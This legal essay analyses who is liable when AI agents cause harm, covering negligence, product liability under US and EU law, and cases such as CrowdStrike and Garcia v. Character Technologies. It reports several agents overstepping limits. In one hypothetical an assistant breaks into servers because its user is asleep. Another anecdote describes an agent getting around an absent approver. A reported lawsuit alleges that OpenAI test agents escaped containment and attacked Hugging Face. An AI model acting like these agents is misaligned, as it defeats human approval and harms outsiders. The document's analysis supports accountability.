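If the law attributes everything an agent does to its deployer, the company that trained the model may seem to escape liability. Gabison and Xian describe an economic argument for holding liable whoever could have avoided the accident at the lowest cost. When the error is inside the model, where the shop cannot correct it, that may well be the developer. A rule that always held the shop liable would weaken the developer's reason to fix such errors.

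The usual reply is that attribution determines who must answer to the outsider, not who finally bears the cost. A customer knows which shop made the promise but may not know which company supplied the model. The shop can compensate the customer and then try to recover the money from the model developer. California's rule allows for this because it applies to developers as well as users and lets each present evidence of the other's fault.

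This reply is convincing for most injuries to outsiders. Treating an act as the deployer's does not make it the deployer's alone, and an injured person can also sue a developer that was careless or supplied a defective product. The reply is weaker for contracts, because a customer who relies on the shop's promise has a contract only with the shop, and the shop's claim against the model developer will usually depend on terms the developer wrote.

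## What reasonable care requires of each party

Even when an agent's act counts as the shop's own, someone who sues the shop for negligence must still prove that it was careless. The same is true of a claim against the company that built the agent or trained the model. IMDA's working group found the elements of negligence much the same across common law countries, whose legal systems descend from England's. The claimant has to prove that:

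1. the defendant owed the claimant a duty to take care;
2. the defendant breached that duty by doing less than a reasonable person in its position would have done;
3. the breach caused the claimant's loss;
4. the loss was not too *remote*, meaning that it was of a type the defendant could reasonably have foreseen;
5. the loss has an amount that evidence can establish.

The working group judged breach by considering what each party could change, and then which of those changes a reasonable party would have made. The shop cannot retrain the model, so it is not careless for failing to do so. But the shop can decide how much money its agent may send, which the model developer cannot.

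### Alice's midnight booking

The group tested this idea on its hypothetical about an assistant that breaks into a cloud provider to book a class. Company Y sells the assistant, which clicks and types in a web browser as a person would. Y's terms forbid illegal uses and warn that the assistant may act unexpectedly, but make users responsible for whatever it does. The user, Alice, gives the assistant a link to a document with her contact and card details. With every new task, she tells it to ask before taking any sensitive or high-impact step, such as making a purchase.

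On the night of the booking, the cloud provider, Z, is down for maintenance, as its service agreement allows. The break-in causes Z more downtime and exposes customers' data, and some of those customers lose money to identity theft. The table lists what the group thought reasonable care might require.

| Party | What it controls | What care might require | What the group left open |
|---|---|---|---|
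| Model developer | Training, safety tests and built-in limits | Training the model to follow instructions and avoid illegal or harmful acts, and disclosing remaining weaknesses | Whether it must do more than address general risks |
| Tool provider | How the browser tool works and who can use it | Supplying a tool that works correctly, as this one did | Whether it should also block some actions, such as visits to sites known to be harmful |
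| Y, the system provider | Standing instructions, choice of tools and approval features | Testing the agent, adding safeguards if it does badly, letting users supervise it and disclosing risks | Whether it owed a duty to outsiders such as Z |
| Alice, the user | Her request, the limits she sets and her supervision | Telling the agent to ask first, and monitoring it | How much monitoring to expect of a "reasonable non-technical user" |
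| Z, the cloud provider | Its own security | Industry-standard protection, which it had | Whether it should have prepared for agents in particular |
| People whose data leaked | Where they keep their documents | Nothing more | |

Members disagreed about how much reasonable care requires of the model developer. Some would expect the developer to deal only with general risks, because its model has too many uses to anticipate them all. Others would expect more, because it has the most control over the model. In Alice's case, both views give much the same result. A developer cannot plan for class bookings, but almost no legitimate errand involves breaking into a company's servers, so a tendency to do that is a general risk. The disagreement matters more for a wrong refund, because the correct amount depends on the shop's prices and policies.

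Y may have left a gap in its template. Alice told the agent to ask her, but the hypothetical mentions no rule for what it should do if she did not answer. Y could have made silence mean "no" for all its users, though they would occasionally have missed a class. The group heard about a similar case in which a real agent had fixed a bug and needed the head of engineering's approval to deploy the fix. He was off work in another time zone, so the agent found a way around the approval step. The example supported the view that guardrails may not be enough. Companies now also have notice that an agent may bypass an absent approver, so a careful company would have ordinary software block the action until someone approves it.

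The agent's written reasoning makes it harder to judge whether Alice's instructions contributed to the break-in. The agent wrote that the break-in was a high-impact step that would normally require her permission, but that she was asleep and the class might fill up. An instruction to do nothing if she did not reply would have directly addressed this reason. The group considered the argument that any weakness in her instructions was irrelevant because the agent would have ignored better ones too, but that goes too far. The written reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its choice, so replaying the task many times with the extra instruction would be better evidence.

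Even if Y was careless, it might not have owed Z or Z's customers a duty of care. Singapore's courts require *proximity*, a sufficiently close relationship between the parties. Some members feared that a duty to everyone an agent might affect would be a duty to the whole world. Others replied that Y intended people to use its product at scale, and that the public already expects software companies to fix security flaws. They also argued that a company with more control over an agent should consider the agent's potential victims. This last argument is a good reason to recognise a duty, since outsiders cannot protect themselves by negotiating with Y.

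### Foreseeing a harm without foreseeing the act

The group thought that the losses in Alice's case might be too remote, because breaking into servers is an extreme escalation from running errands. Whether that argument succeeds depends on what the defendant has to foresee. The foreseeable risk of some harm matters to whether there is a duty, and the foreseeable type of harm, such as physical injury or financial loss, limits what the claimant can recover. How the harm comes about generally does not have to be foreseeable.

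For the last rule, IMDA cites a Singapore decision that follows *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, a 1963 House of Lords case from Edinburgh. Post Office workers had left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A lamp fell in, and the resulting explosion badly burned an eight-year-old boy. The boy won because burns from an unattended lamp were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not.

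In the refund example, the model's choice of 4,800 is part of how the harm happened. The type of harm is overpayment, which was easy to foresee because a tool that only sends refunds can go wrong in few ways. It can send the wrong amount, refund the wrong order, or pay when the shop owes nothing.

An agent with a browser or a shell can do many kinds of harm, so the type of harm is harder to foresee. In judging foreseeability, a court should consider who was likely to suffer as well as what they might lose. The group discussed a company whose trading agent unexpectedly steals from other people's accounts. One view was that the company should have foreseen financial losses, from bad trades for example, so the theft was only an unexpected manner of causing them. But bad trades mainly hurt the company or its clients, while theft hurts strangers. "Financial loss" is too broad a category if it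 makes theft foreseeable merely because bad trades were.

Some members went further and argued that, because everyone now knows agents behave unpredictably, anyone who builds or uses one has foreseen that it may do something unexpected. If a court accepted this without specifying a type of harm, foreseeability would no longer limit anyone's liability. A better approach is to consider what the agent's access allowed it to do and what similar agents had already done.

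### One error in 10,000 calls

A harm can be very unlikely on any one occasion and almost certain over many. Suppose the shop's agent supplies a wrong amount once in every 10,000 calls. The complaint that the shop replayed, which led to an overpayment in 30 of 100 runs, was unusually difficult. On an ordinary call, the best prediction is that the amount will be right. But over a million calls, the expected number of errors is

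1,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 100.

If the errors are independent, the total will usually be between 80 and 120, and the shop is more likely than not to see its first error within about 7,000 calls. The errors may instead come in clusters, for example after a change of model, which would put more errors on the bad days without reducing the average.

An employee who passes one complaint to the agent takes a 1 in 10,000 risk of an error. The template's author takes that risk a million times, because one tool definition governs every call. The author should therefore plan for about 100 errors, even though nobody can predict which calls will produce them.

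The American judge Learned Hand proposed a way to decide whether a precaution is worth taking. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank while the employee responsible for it was away. Hand wrote that an owner's duty depends on the burden of a precaution (B), the probability of harm without it (P) and the size of the loss (L). Omitting the precaution is negligent if

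B < P × L.

Suppose every wrong amount costs the shop 4,752, as the original one did. The 100 errors expected in a million calls would then cost it 475,200. For 2,000, a programmer can write and test a cap that sends any refund above 100 to an employee. Two genuine refunds in every 1,000 exceed the cap. Each check takes the employee 15 minutes, which costs 5 at a wage of 20 an hour. If the cap catches 97 of the 100 errors, about the same proportion as in the earlier replay, the employee makes 2,097 checks. The cap then costs about 12,500 in total and prevents about 461,000 in losses.

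The shop doesn't need a precise error rate to reach this conclusion, because the cap pays for itself if it stops three such overpayments in a million calls. Measuring the rate of a rare error takes many tests. If the shop tests 300 old complaints and finds no errors, it can be about 95% confident only that the rate is below 1 in 100, which still allows for up to 10,000 errors in a million calls. It would need about 30,000 tests without an error to be equally confident that the rate was below 1 in 10,000. A small test with no errors is therefore not a good reason to leave out the cap.

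The result also depends on whose calls a court counts. A small shop that issues 1,000 refunds a year has an expected annual loss of about 475, so a cap that costs 2,000 to build would take more than four years to pay for itself. But a system provider that sells the same agent to 1,000 such shops can build the cap once and let each shop set the limit. The provider therefore has much less excuse for leaving it out than any one shop does.

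The cost of each further precaution has to be compared with the loss that remains after the earlier ones. Having an employee spend 30 seconds checking each of a million refunds would cost about 167,000, which is less than the expected loss without a cap. With the cap, only about three errors remain, costing roughly 14,000 in total, so checking every refund would cost almost twelve times as much as it could save.

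Hand's formula is less useful when nobody can sensibly quantify the harm, as with the exposure of private documents. It also does not determine who can sue. The shop is not negligent towards anyone else merely because it loses its own money. The shop would be the claimant against the system provider, and its own carelessness could reduce what it recovers. Many American courts also refuse negligence claims for purely financial loss between companies that have a contract, and leave them to the contract's terms.

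### The unchecked input at CrowdStrike

Long before language models existed, programmers had a norm that a program should check its inputs before acting on them. In July 2024, a missing check in software from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. No AI model chose the faulty input. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) shows how an error that people built into a system can remain harmless for months until the system receives a particular value.

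CrowdStrike's Falcon software looks for signs of an attack on a computer. Part of it runs in the *kernel*, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole machine. Engineers regularly send it new patterns to look for, written to fit a form called a "template type". In February 2024, the company introduced a template type that defined 21 fields, but the code that used it supplied only 20 values.

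Nobody noticed because the tests and the first updates had a *wildcard*, which accepts anything, in the last field. On 19 July, CrowdStrike released an update with a specific criterion in that field. The software tried to read a 21st value, went past the end of the list in memory, and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike made six findings and announced changes for each.

| Finding | Change |
|---|---|
| The build process did not compare the number of fields with the number of values | The build tool now makes this comparison |
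| The software did not check that a value existed before reading it | Programmers added that check and supplied the missing value |
| All 12 automated test cases used a wildcard in the last field | Tests now use a specific criterion in every field |
| The program that validated updates assumed there would be 21 values | CrowdStrike added checks for criteria with no matching value |
| Engineers had tested the form with one sample update, not with each new one | They now test every update |
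| The update did not go out in stages | Updates now go to small groups first, and customers can control when and where they install them |

The root-cause analysis does not discuss negligence, but its dates suggest that the precautions took little time to develop. CrowdStrike developed the comparison of fields and values on the day of the crash and added the check on reading six days later. Later repairs don't prove earlier carelessness, and American courts generally exclude them as evidence of it, partly to avoid discouraging repairs. A better argument for carelessness is that programmers already knew to check the length of a list before reading from it, and that a failure in the kernel could do enormous damage.

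Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and sued CrowdStrike in Georgia in October 2024, alleging that the company "cut corners", according to ABC News' *Delta sues cybersecurity firm CrowdStrike over tech outage that canceled flights*. Its claims include *gross negligence*, which means an extreme lack of care rather than ordinary carelessness. CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* reports that Delta alleges CrowdStrike released the update without even minimal testing or a staged rollout. CrowdStrike's analysis supports the complaint about staging, but it describes some testing, though the tests were badly chosen. CrowdStrike and Microsoft blame Delta's slow recovery on its outdated systems and refusal of help. That argument could limit the damages even if CrowdStrike was careless.

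On 16 May 2025 the judge allowed part of the case to continue. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* lists fraud, product liability and deceptive practices among the dismissed claims, and mentions a possible contractual cap on damages. But ch-aviation's *US court allows Delta to pursue lawsuit over cyber outage* reports that every claim survived except two that Delta had withdrawn. Both report that the gross negligence claim survived. CrowdStrike's *Commitments and Contingencies*, a legal note in its annual report of March 2026, confirms that the judge granted the company's motion to dismiss only in part, and says the exchange of evidence is ongoing. No court had yet decided whether CrowdStrike was careless.

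Passengers who sued CrowdStrike separately for negligence and public nuisance fared worse. A federal court dismissed their case in June 2025, and their appeal was still pending in March 2026.

### Valid arguments that are wrong

CrowdStrike's software needed a format check to confirm that a 21st value existed. A language model can supply an argument that passes every format check and is still wrong. For example, 48 and 4,800 are both valid numbers, and the identifier in PocketOS's deletion request belonged to a real volume.

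Software can catch some errors of substance by comparing the argument with other facts. The shop's software could compare the refund with the price on the order, and Railway's could have checked whether a live service was using the volume. A reasonable programmer should build in such comparisons when the facts are available and the harm could be serious. A cap on refunds is cruder and would let through a refund of 90 when the shop owed 48.

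Sometimes there is no reliable fact to check a decision against. If a customer complains that a lamp arrived scratched, the right refund might be 10 or 20, and the shop may be using a model because no rule covers every scratch. Reasonable care then means limiting the consequences of a bad judgement, for example by capping the total a customer can receive in a month or by delaying an irreversible action, as Railway did when it introduced its 48-hour wait. A company that has done this has a good answer to a charge of negligence when a small error gets through.

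### Approval that someone can actually give

Human approval can catch errors that a rule would miss, but only if the person has a realistic chance of noticing them. If one in every 10,000 refunds has a wrong amount, the employee who approves 960 a day will see an error only about once every ten working days. A system provider that relied on that employee to catch errors would have designed a system in which the employee was unlikely to be paying attention.

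The cap would give the employee a much better task. Of the 2,097 refunds the employee would review, 97 are wrong, or about one in 22. Spending 15 minutes on each, the employee would have time to look at the order and would find about three errors every two days. IMDA's group similarly suggested letting deployers reserve human approval for significant decisions and monitor routine ones. It accepted that meaningful human review becomes harder as agents work faster.

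The approver also needs the power to refuse. If the shop disciplines employees for slowing the queue, the approver has little real control, even if the screen clearly shows the amount owed.

### Warnings as a form of care

A warning can be reasonable care when it lets someone else take a precaution. The group suggested that model developers disclose gaps in how well a model follows instructions, how often it asks for human confirmation, and any tendency towards *reward hacking* (achieving a high score without doing the intended task). If Y learned that a model sometimes went ahead without approval when the approver was absent, Y could add a block or choose another model.

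Y's warning that its agent "may sometimes take unexpected actions" gave Alice nothing comparable to act on. She could only stop using the agent or watch it constantly, which would defeat its purpose. The group acknowledged that a general-purpose agent has too many possible failures for its maker to list. But a company can warn of failures it has seen in testing, and a general warning is a poor substitute for that.

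A warning also has to reach someone who can act on it. Railway's documentation stated that its API deleted volumes permanently, but the agent sent the request when no one at PocketOS had decided to delete anything. When software may send the request, a delay before deletion is better protection than a warning in the documentation.

A disclaimer differs from a warning because its purpose is to shift responsibility. The group thought Y's disclaimer might limit or prevent a duty to Alice. It should protect Y much less against claims by Z and the people whose data leaked, since they never agreed to Y's terms and couldn't act on them. A broad warning can even help a claimant, because it shows that the company knew its agent might do something unexpected, though not that it foresaw a particular type of harm.

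### California's case against OpenAI

California filed a lawsuit on 16 November 2026 that may test how courts treat a developer that knew its agents were unpredictable. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an environment meant to isolate them and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", alleging that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

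Control is simpler to divide here than in Alice's case, because OpenAI trained the models, ran the agents and was responsible for containing them. The state alleges that OpenAI deliberately left out or removed protections during experiments, missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The state also points out that OpenAI had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade.

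If the state proves these allegations, it will have strong evidence that OpenAI could foresee the type of harm. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the agents exploited a previously unknown vulnerability, but that concerns how the harm occurred rather than its type. The state alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but only the incidents OpenAI knew about before the attack can show what it should have foreseen.

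OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit singles out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He also cited the reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July. Pointing to the other labs could hurt OpenAI as well as help it, because a problem that every lab has identified is foreseeable. Following common practice also doesn't prove that a company took reasonable care. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand held the owners of two tugboats responsible for losing barges in a storm because the tugs lacked working radios to receive weather warnings, even though most tug owners did not supply them. He reasoned that an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution.

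California's case against OpenAI may leave the standard of care unsettled because the state is suing for unfair competition and public nuisance, not negligence. It wants a court to change OpenAI's practices and make the company give up profits from the allegedly risky conduct. A judge could decide the case by finding that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, without determining what a reasonable developer would have done.

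Congress could settle more of this by statute. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warns that current law could leave nobody liable when an agent does something that would be a crime for a human (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed making developers liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. Courts would still have to decide which limits were reasonable. A draft bill from Representative Lori Trahan would avoid that question by holding developers responsible even if they had taken reasonable care.

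## When the workflow or the model is a defective product

*Product liability* law already makes companies pay for some harm even if they took reasonable care, as Trahan's bill would. A manufacturer must pay for harm caused by a *defect* in its product, meaning a lack of the safety people are entitled to expect. Liability depends on the product's safety rather than on the company's conduct, which is what courts examine in a negligence case.

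Product liability mainly covers injury and property damage and usually excludes purely financial losses, so the shop's loss of 4,752 would not normally count. A second invented example involves property damage. A company sells homeowners a heating agent that reads their messages and calls `set_temperature(degrees)`. A homeowner leaving for a winter holiday asks it to keep the house at 16 degrees. The model supplies 1, and the software accepts it because 1 is a valid number and nobody at the company had written a minimum temperature into the code. During a hard frost, a pipe bursts and floods the kitchen, which costs €6,000 to repair.

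### Three kinds of defect in American law

The Restatement's 1998 volume on product liability has three categories of defect. Courts have widely adopted them, according to the CALI casebook chapter *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*.

- A *manufacturing defect* is a departure from the product's intended design, such as a crack in one bottle out of a batch.
- A *design defect* exists when a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and the product is not reasonably safe without it. Every unit has the same defect.
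- A *failure to warn* exists when reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and the product is not reasonably safe without them.

Only liability for manufacturing defects is fully strict, because the manufacturer is liable for a cracked bottle however carefully it ran the factory. Liability for design defects and inadequate warnings depends on what was reasonable, which brings it close to negligence.

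The model that supplied the wrong temperature, 1, was working as its developer built it, so the error is not a manufacturing defect. A model of this kind makes occasional errors even when it works as designed, and this one has the same numerical weights as the model that supplies correct settings in every other house. The error resembles the cracked bottle in that the agent gets nearly every other setting right, but the homeowner bought an agent, not a single setting. A corrupted copy of the weights on one server would be a manufacturing defect.

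A design claim against the heating agent is much stronger. Suppose the model drops a digit once in 10,000 settings. If 5,000 homes each change the temperature four times a week, the agent will make about two such errors a week. The alternative design, a line of code that refuses any setting below 7 degrees, would have saved the kitchen.

The same claim against the model is harder to prove. The homeowner would have to identify a different way to build it that would have reduced the errors at a reasonable cost without making it worse at other things. A rival model with fewer errors might be evidence that such a design was available, unless it is simply larger and more expensive to run.

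A failure-to-warn claim, like a negligence claim, depends on who could have acted on the warning. The heating company could have responded to a published error rate by adding a minimum, but a homeowner on a plane could not have acted on it.

A defect here is either an error rate too high for the model's expected uses or a template that lets one error do serious damage, so a single bad argument is not a defect in itself.

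### Software and models under the European directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* replaces a 1985 law and does not use the three American categories. It covers products that a company places on the EU market or puts into service after 8 December 2026. The original text gave 9 December, but a correction in May 2026 changed the date. An agent sold earlier remains under the old law, although a later update that substantially modifies it can bring it under the new one.

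Software is a product under the directive, whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud, according to its recitals, which help courts interpret the articles. A *component* can be anything, tangible or not, that is part of a product or connected to it, so a model that the heating agent reaches over the internet qualifies. Free, open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity is exempt. If the heating company had used such a model from volunteers, the homeowner could sue the company but not the volunteers.

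*Manufacturer's control* determines which parts a manufacturer is responsible for, and for how long. A component is within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer integrates or supplies it, or consents to someone else doing so. Making a connection technically possible or recommending a brand is not enough. The heating company is responsible for the model it chose, but not for a weather tool that a homeowner adds through an open interface.

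The product also stays within the manufacturer's control as long as the manufacturer can update it. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale, but not if the defect comes from software within its control or from a missing safety update. If the heating company's supplier replaces the model in March with a worse one, the heating company cannot escape liability by proving that the agent was safe when the homeowner bought it in January.

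Article 7 counts a product as defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, or less safe than European or national law requires. The standard is what the public at large may expect, not what one customer hoped for. A court must consider all the circumstances, including:

- reasonably foreseeable use, which covers some kinds of misuse;
- the effect of any ability to keep learning after release;
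- the foreseeable effect of other products connected to this one.

The homeowner does not have to propose a better design, but a model is not defective just because a better one has been released.

Warnings protect a manufacturer less under this directive than in negligence. According to the recitals, a company cannot avoid liability simply by listing every conceivable side effect, and Article 15 bars contract terms that limit liability towards the injured person. Under another recital, a manufacturer should remain liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour and that behaviour causes harm. That recital is mainly about products that learn after release, so a developer could argue that it does not apply to a model that has finished training. Even so, the warning that Alice's assistant "may sometimes take unexpected actions" would be a poor defence.

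Article 8 makes a manufacturer liable for its defective product, including any defective component within its control. The component's manufacturer is also liable if the component made the product defective. If a manufacturer is based outside the EU, as many model developers are, the injured person can also claim from its importer or its authorised representative in the EU.

The directive has no separate category for deployers. A business that merely uses an agent it bought is not liable for the agent's defects under these rules. It becomes a manufacturer if it builds an agent for its own use, as the refund shop might, or substantially modifies one outside the original manufacturer's control before putting it into service. Unless product safety rules set a different threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's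 risk assessment did not foresee and also creates or increases a danger. Giving a chat agent the power to move money could qualify, but rewriting its greeting would not. A company that sells an agent for every kind of task will struggle to argue that it did not foresee a customer's use.

### When the maker of a component escapes

Article 11(1)(f) is the provision closest to the division between the template and the model's choice. It exempts the manufacturer of a defective component from liability if that manufacturer proves that the finished product's defectiveness "is attributable to the design of that product or to the instructions" it received from the finished product's manufacturer.

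The product's design includes most of what people put in a template, such as permissions, checks and limits. "Instructions" means only what one manufacturer tells another, which is narrower than programmers might expect. An example is an order for a special version of the model that never asks users for confirmation. The heating company's standing instructions go to the model, not to its developer, so they are better treated as part of the product's design. The exemption can apply in both cases.

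In the first case, a sound model runs in a workflow that sets no minimum temperature. The model that caused the kitchen flood makes few errors compared with similar models, and its developer has published the error rate. The heating agent is still defective, because people are entitled to expect that one wrong digit will not let their pipes freeze. The heating company is liable. The model developer can argue that Article 8 does not apply to it because its model is not defective. If a court disagreed, the developer could still try to prove that the agent was unsafe because it had no minimum temperature.

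A careful workflow can also contain a model with a known fault. The heating company's code rejects any setting below 7, and the company has tested the agent in hundreds of homes. The developer then releases a new version of the model without telling anyone that, in its own tests, this version dropped the first digit of one number in 50. A homeowner asks for 18 degrees in a conservatory full of orchids. The model supplies 8, and orchids worth €3,000 die. The code accepts the setting because 8 is above the minimum and would be a sensible temperature for an empty room.

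This model is a defective component. The homeowner does not have to prove that the developer knew of the fault. But because the developer did know, it cannot use the *development risk defence*, which covers defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time.

To use Article 11(1)(f), the developer would have to prove that the heating agent's design was to blame. If it could do so by arguing that choosing this model was a design decision, the makers of defective components would almost never be liable, since somebody chose every component in a product. The developer could argue more plausibly that the agent should have asked the homeowner to confirm the temperature, but people do not expect to confirm every routine change.

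The heating company is also liable because it integrated the defective model, and the care it took is no defence. It may then try to recover the money from the developer.

The case is harder when the faulty model supplies 1 and there is also no minimum. The article does not specify whether the developer escapes liability when the defectiveness is only partly attributable to the product's design. It probably should not escape. Under the recitals, an injured person should be able to claim from both manufacturers when one puts the other's defective component into its product. Otherwise, a developer that concealed a serious fault could escape liability because its customer had made a separate mistake.

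### Getting the evidence

The homeowner who returns to a flooded kitchen probably doesn't know why the agent chose 1 degree, but must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link. Article 9 helps by requiring a defendant to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has made a plausible case. Courts must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. According to the recitals, a defendant may have to create new documents by compiling the evidence it has. Here, that could mean a list of every setting below 7 degrees that its agents have made.

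Article 10 then lets the court presume some of what the homeowner would otherwise have to prove.

| Situation | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant fails to disclose evidence as required | The product is defective |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The product is defective |
| An obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the damage | The product is defective |
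| The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
| Technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, but a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. If a heating agent chooses 1 degree when its owner asked for 16, that probably counts as an obvious malfunction, so the homeowner may not need to discuss how the model works. For less obvious failures, the claimant can use the presumption in the last row. Under the recitals, the claimant can do so without explaining the AI system's characteristics or how they make proof difficult.

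But Article 9 covers only evidence that a defendant has, and the directive sets no rules for disclosure by third parties. If the orchid owner sues only the heating company, the developer's test results may remain secret, which is a good reason to sue both. A company that never kept a log has none to disclose. Under the recitals, a missing log is grounds for presuming a defect if the law required the product to be able to keep one, but not every agent is subject to such a law.

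### Why a loss like PocketOS's falls outside

The directive would not cover an incident like the deletion of PocketOS's database, even if it happened in Europe next year. Only *natural persons*, meaning people rather than companies, can claim for their losses. Article 6 lets them claim for death, injury, damaged property and destroyed data, but excludes property they use exclusively for work and any data they use for work.

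The rule is stricter for data than for other property, because it excludes data with any professional use. If an agent's defect destroys a laptop that a self-employed photographer used for both work and family, she can claim for the laptop but not for a contacts file that held both clients and relatives. According to the recitals, the exclusion is meant to avoid an excessive number of lawsuits.

The drivers who found no record of their bookings were natural persons, but they would probably recover nothing either, because they lost time and money and the recitals exclude *pure economic loss*, meaning financial loss that does not result from injury or from damage to property or data. The recitals also exclude privacy infringements and distinguish the destruction of data from a leak, so the people whose documents Alice's assistant exposed would have to rely on other laws. If a company restores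 someone's lost family photos for free, the loss of data may not count as material.

Businesses can still sue for negligence or breach of contract, because the directive leaves those claims intact. That may be enough for a large company that negotiates its contracts, but it is much less help to a small one that accepted its suppliers' standard terms. When agents that write code or answer customers for businesses fail, they will mostly damage business data and income, so the directive will apply to few of their failures.

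### How far member states have got

The EU's Product Liability Directive works through national laws, which all 27 member states had to adopt by 9 December 2026. *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey by the law firm Reed Smith from less than four months before the deadline, found that only Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia had finished. Twelve states had draft laws, with Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands furthest along. Seven had taken early steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. If a state misses the deadline, an injured person there generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company, though courts should interpret existing national law in line with it where they can.

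National laws will also differ. Covington (2025), another law firm, whose survey runs to August 2026, reports that most states with published laws or bills are keeping the development risk defence, while Finland's bill leaves it out. This could matter if a developer tested a model thoroughly but missed a strange fault. The defence depends on the most advanced knowledge available anywhere, not on what the developer knew. It might succeed if no existing method could have found the fault, but under Finland's bill the developer would still be liable.

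Disclosure rules will vary too. Denmark's bill lets courts order a defendant to compile new documents from existing information, while Finland's does not. But Reed Smith found that Finland and Sweden use less demanding language for the "excessive difficulties" that trigger a presumption, which might help people injured by agents. EU courts may have to decide whether the directive allows that language.

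### Component parts in American law

American law has a similar rule for components in section 5 of the Restatement's volume on products. A Texas appeals court quoted it in full in *Toshiba International Corp. v. Henry*. A company that sells a component is liable for harm from the finished product in two situations:

1. The component is itself defective, and its defect causes the harm.
2. The seller substantially participates in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration makes the product defective, and that defect causes the harm.

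Otherwise, the *Toshiba* court explained, the maker of a sound component has no duty to analyse the product that someone else builds with it. The same principle can limit the duty to warn. In a case that reached the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit, the trial judge had held that Fuji owed no duty to people who died using a generator, because Fuji had made only the engine.

The meaning of "substantially participates" is crucial for model developers. In *McArthur Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation* (2001), the Tennessee Supreme Court adopted section 5 and the Restatement's comment e, which gives examples. A seller participates if it designs a component specifically for the product or helps to change the product to accommodate the component, but not if it merely gives technical advice or follows a buyer's specifications. A developer that publishes a guide to tool use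 therefore probably does not substantially participate. One whose engineers spend a month fitting the model and its prompts to the heating system probably does, and may be liable for the missing minimum even though the model is sound.

| Case | Heating company, EU and US | Model developer, EU | Model developer, US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound model, no minimum | Liable | Not liable | Liable only if it substantially participated |
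| Faulty model, careful workflow | Liable | Liable | Liable |
| Faulty model, no minimum | Liable | Probably liable, but Article 11(1)(f) is unclear | Liable if the model's defect caused the harm |

The results are similar in Europe and the United States, but the burden of proof differs. In Europe, the developer of a defective model has to prove that the larger product's design was to blame. In the United States, the injured person usually has to prove that the model was defective or that its developer took part in the integration. US law has no equivalent of Article 10's presumption for technical complexity.

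### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In May 2025 a federal court in Florida applied product liability to a chatbot. Megan Garcia's teenage son, Sewell, had died by suicide after conversations with characters on the Character.AI app. She sued Google and the app's maker, Character Technologies, which argued that software is not a product because it is not tangible.

The judge let the product claims proceed. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* explains that she separated complaints about what the characters wrote from complaints about the app's design. She treated the app as a product for the second kind, reasoning that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". On this reasoning, the defect is in what people built around the model's words, not in any particular sentence. The distinction should be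 easier to apply to an agent that uses tools, because a temperature setting does damage through the boiler it controls, not by influencing a reader.

The judge also let Garcia pursue Google as a component manufacturer. Goldman's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* lists the allegations that supported this claim, including that Google invented and first built the underlying model, that it substantially participated in integrating its models into the app, and that the integration made the app defective. Google strongly disagreed, telling Law360 in *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* that it had not created, designed or managed the app "or any component part of it".

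The judge had to assume at this stage that Garcia's allegations were true, so the ruling established only that such claims can go forward. It is also a weak precedent against a developer that only sells access to a model, because Google was allegedly much more involved than that.

### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*, the bill would classify AI systems as products and let people bring product liability claims under federal law. A developer could be liable for a defective design, a failure to warn, a broken express promise, or an unreasonably dangerous product.

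The bill is more lenient toward deployers. A deployer would count as a developer only if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. CongressDocket's *A bill to establish legal standards for advanced artificial intelligence products* adds that a use the developer intended is neither modification nor misuse, and that a court could infer the intended use from how the developer marketed the system. A deployer could also seek dismissal if the developer is available and solvent, according to the National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025).

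This division works well for a business that buys a finished agent and uses it as intended, but less well when the deployer writes part of the template. A developer that advertises an agent for "any business task" might be unable to call any business use a modification, even if the deployer gave the agent a token with full permissions and set no limits. The developer could still argue that its product was not defective, but the bill might not allow a product claim against the deployer for its mistake. The injured person would then have to sue the deployer for ordinary negligence.

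The bill would also make some contract terms unenforceable, including those between a developer and a deployer that unreasonably limit liability for harm from the system. That would make it harder for companies to pass risk down the chain to whichever company has the least bargaining power.

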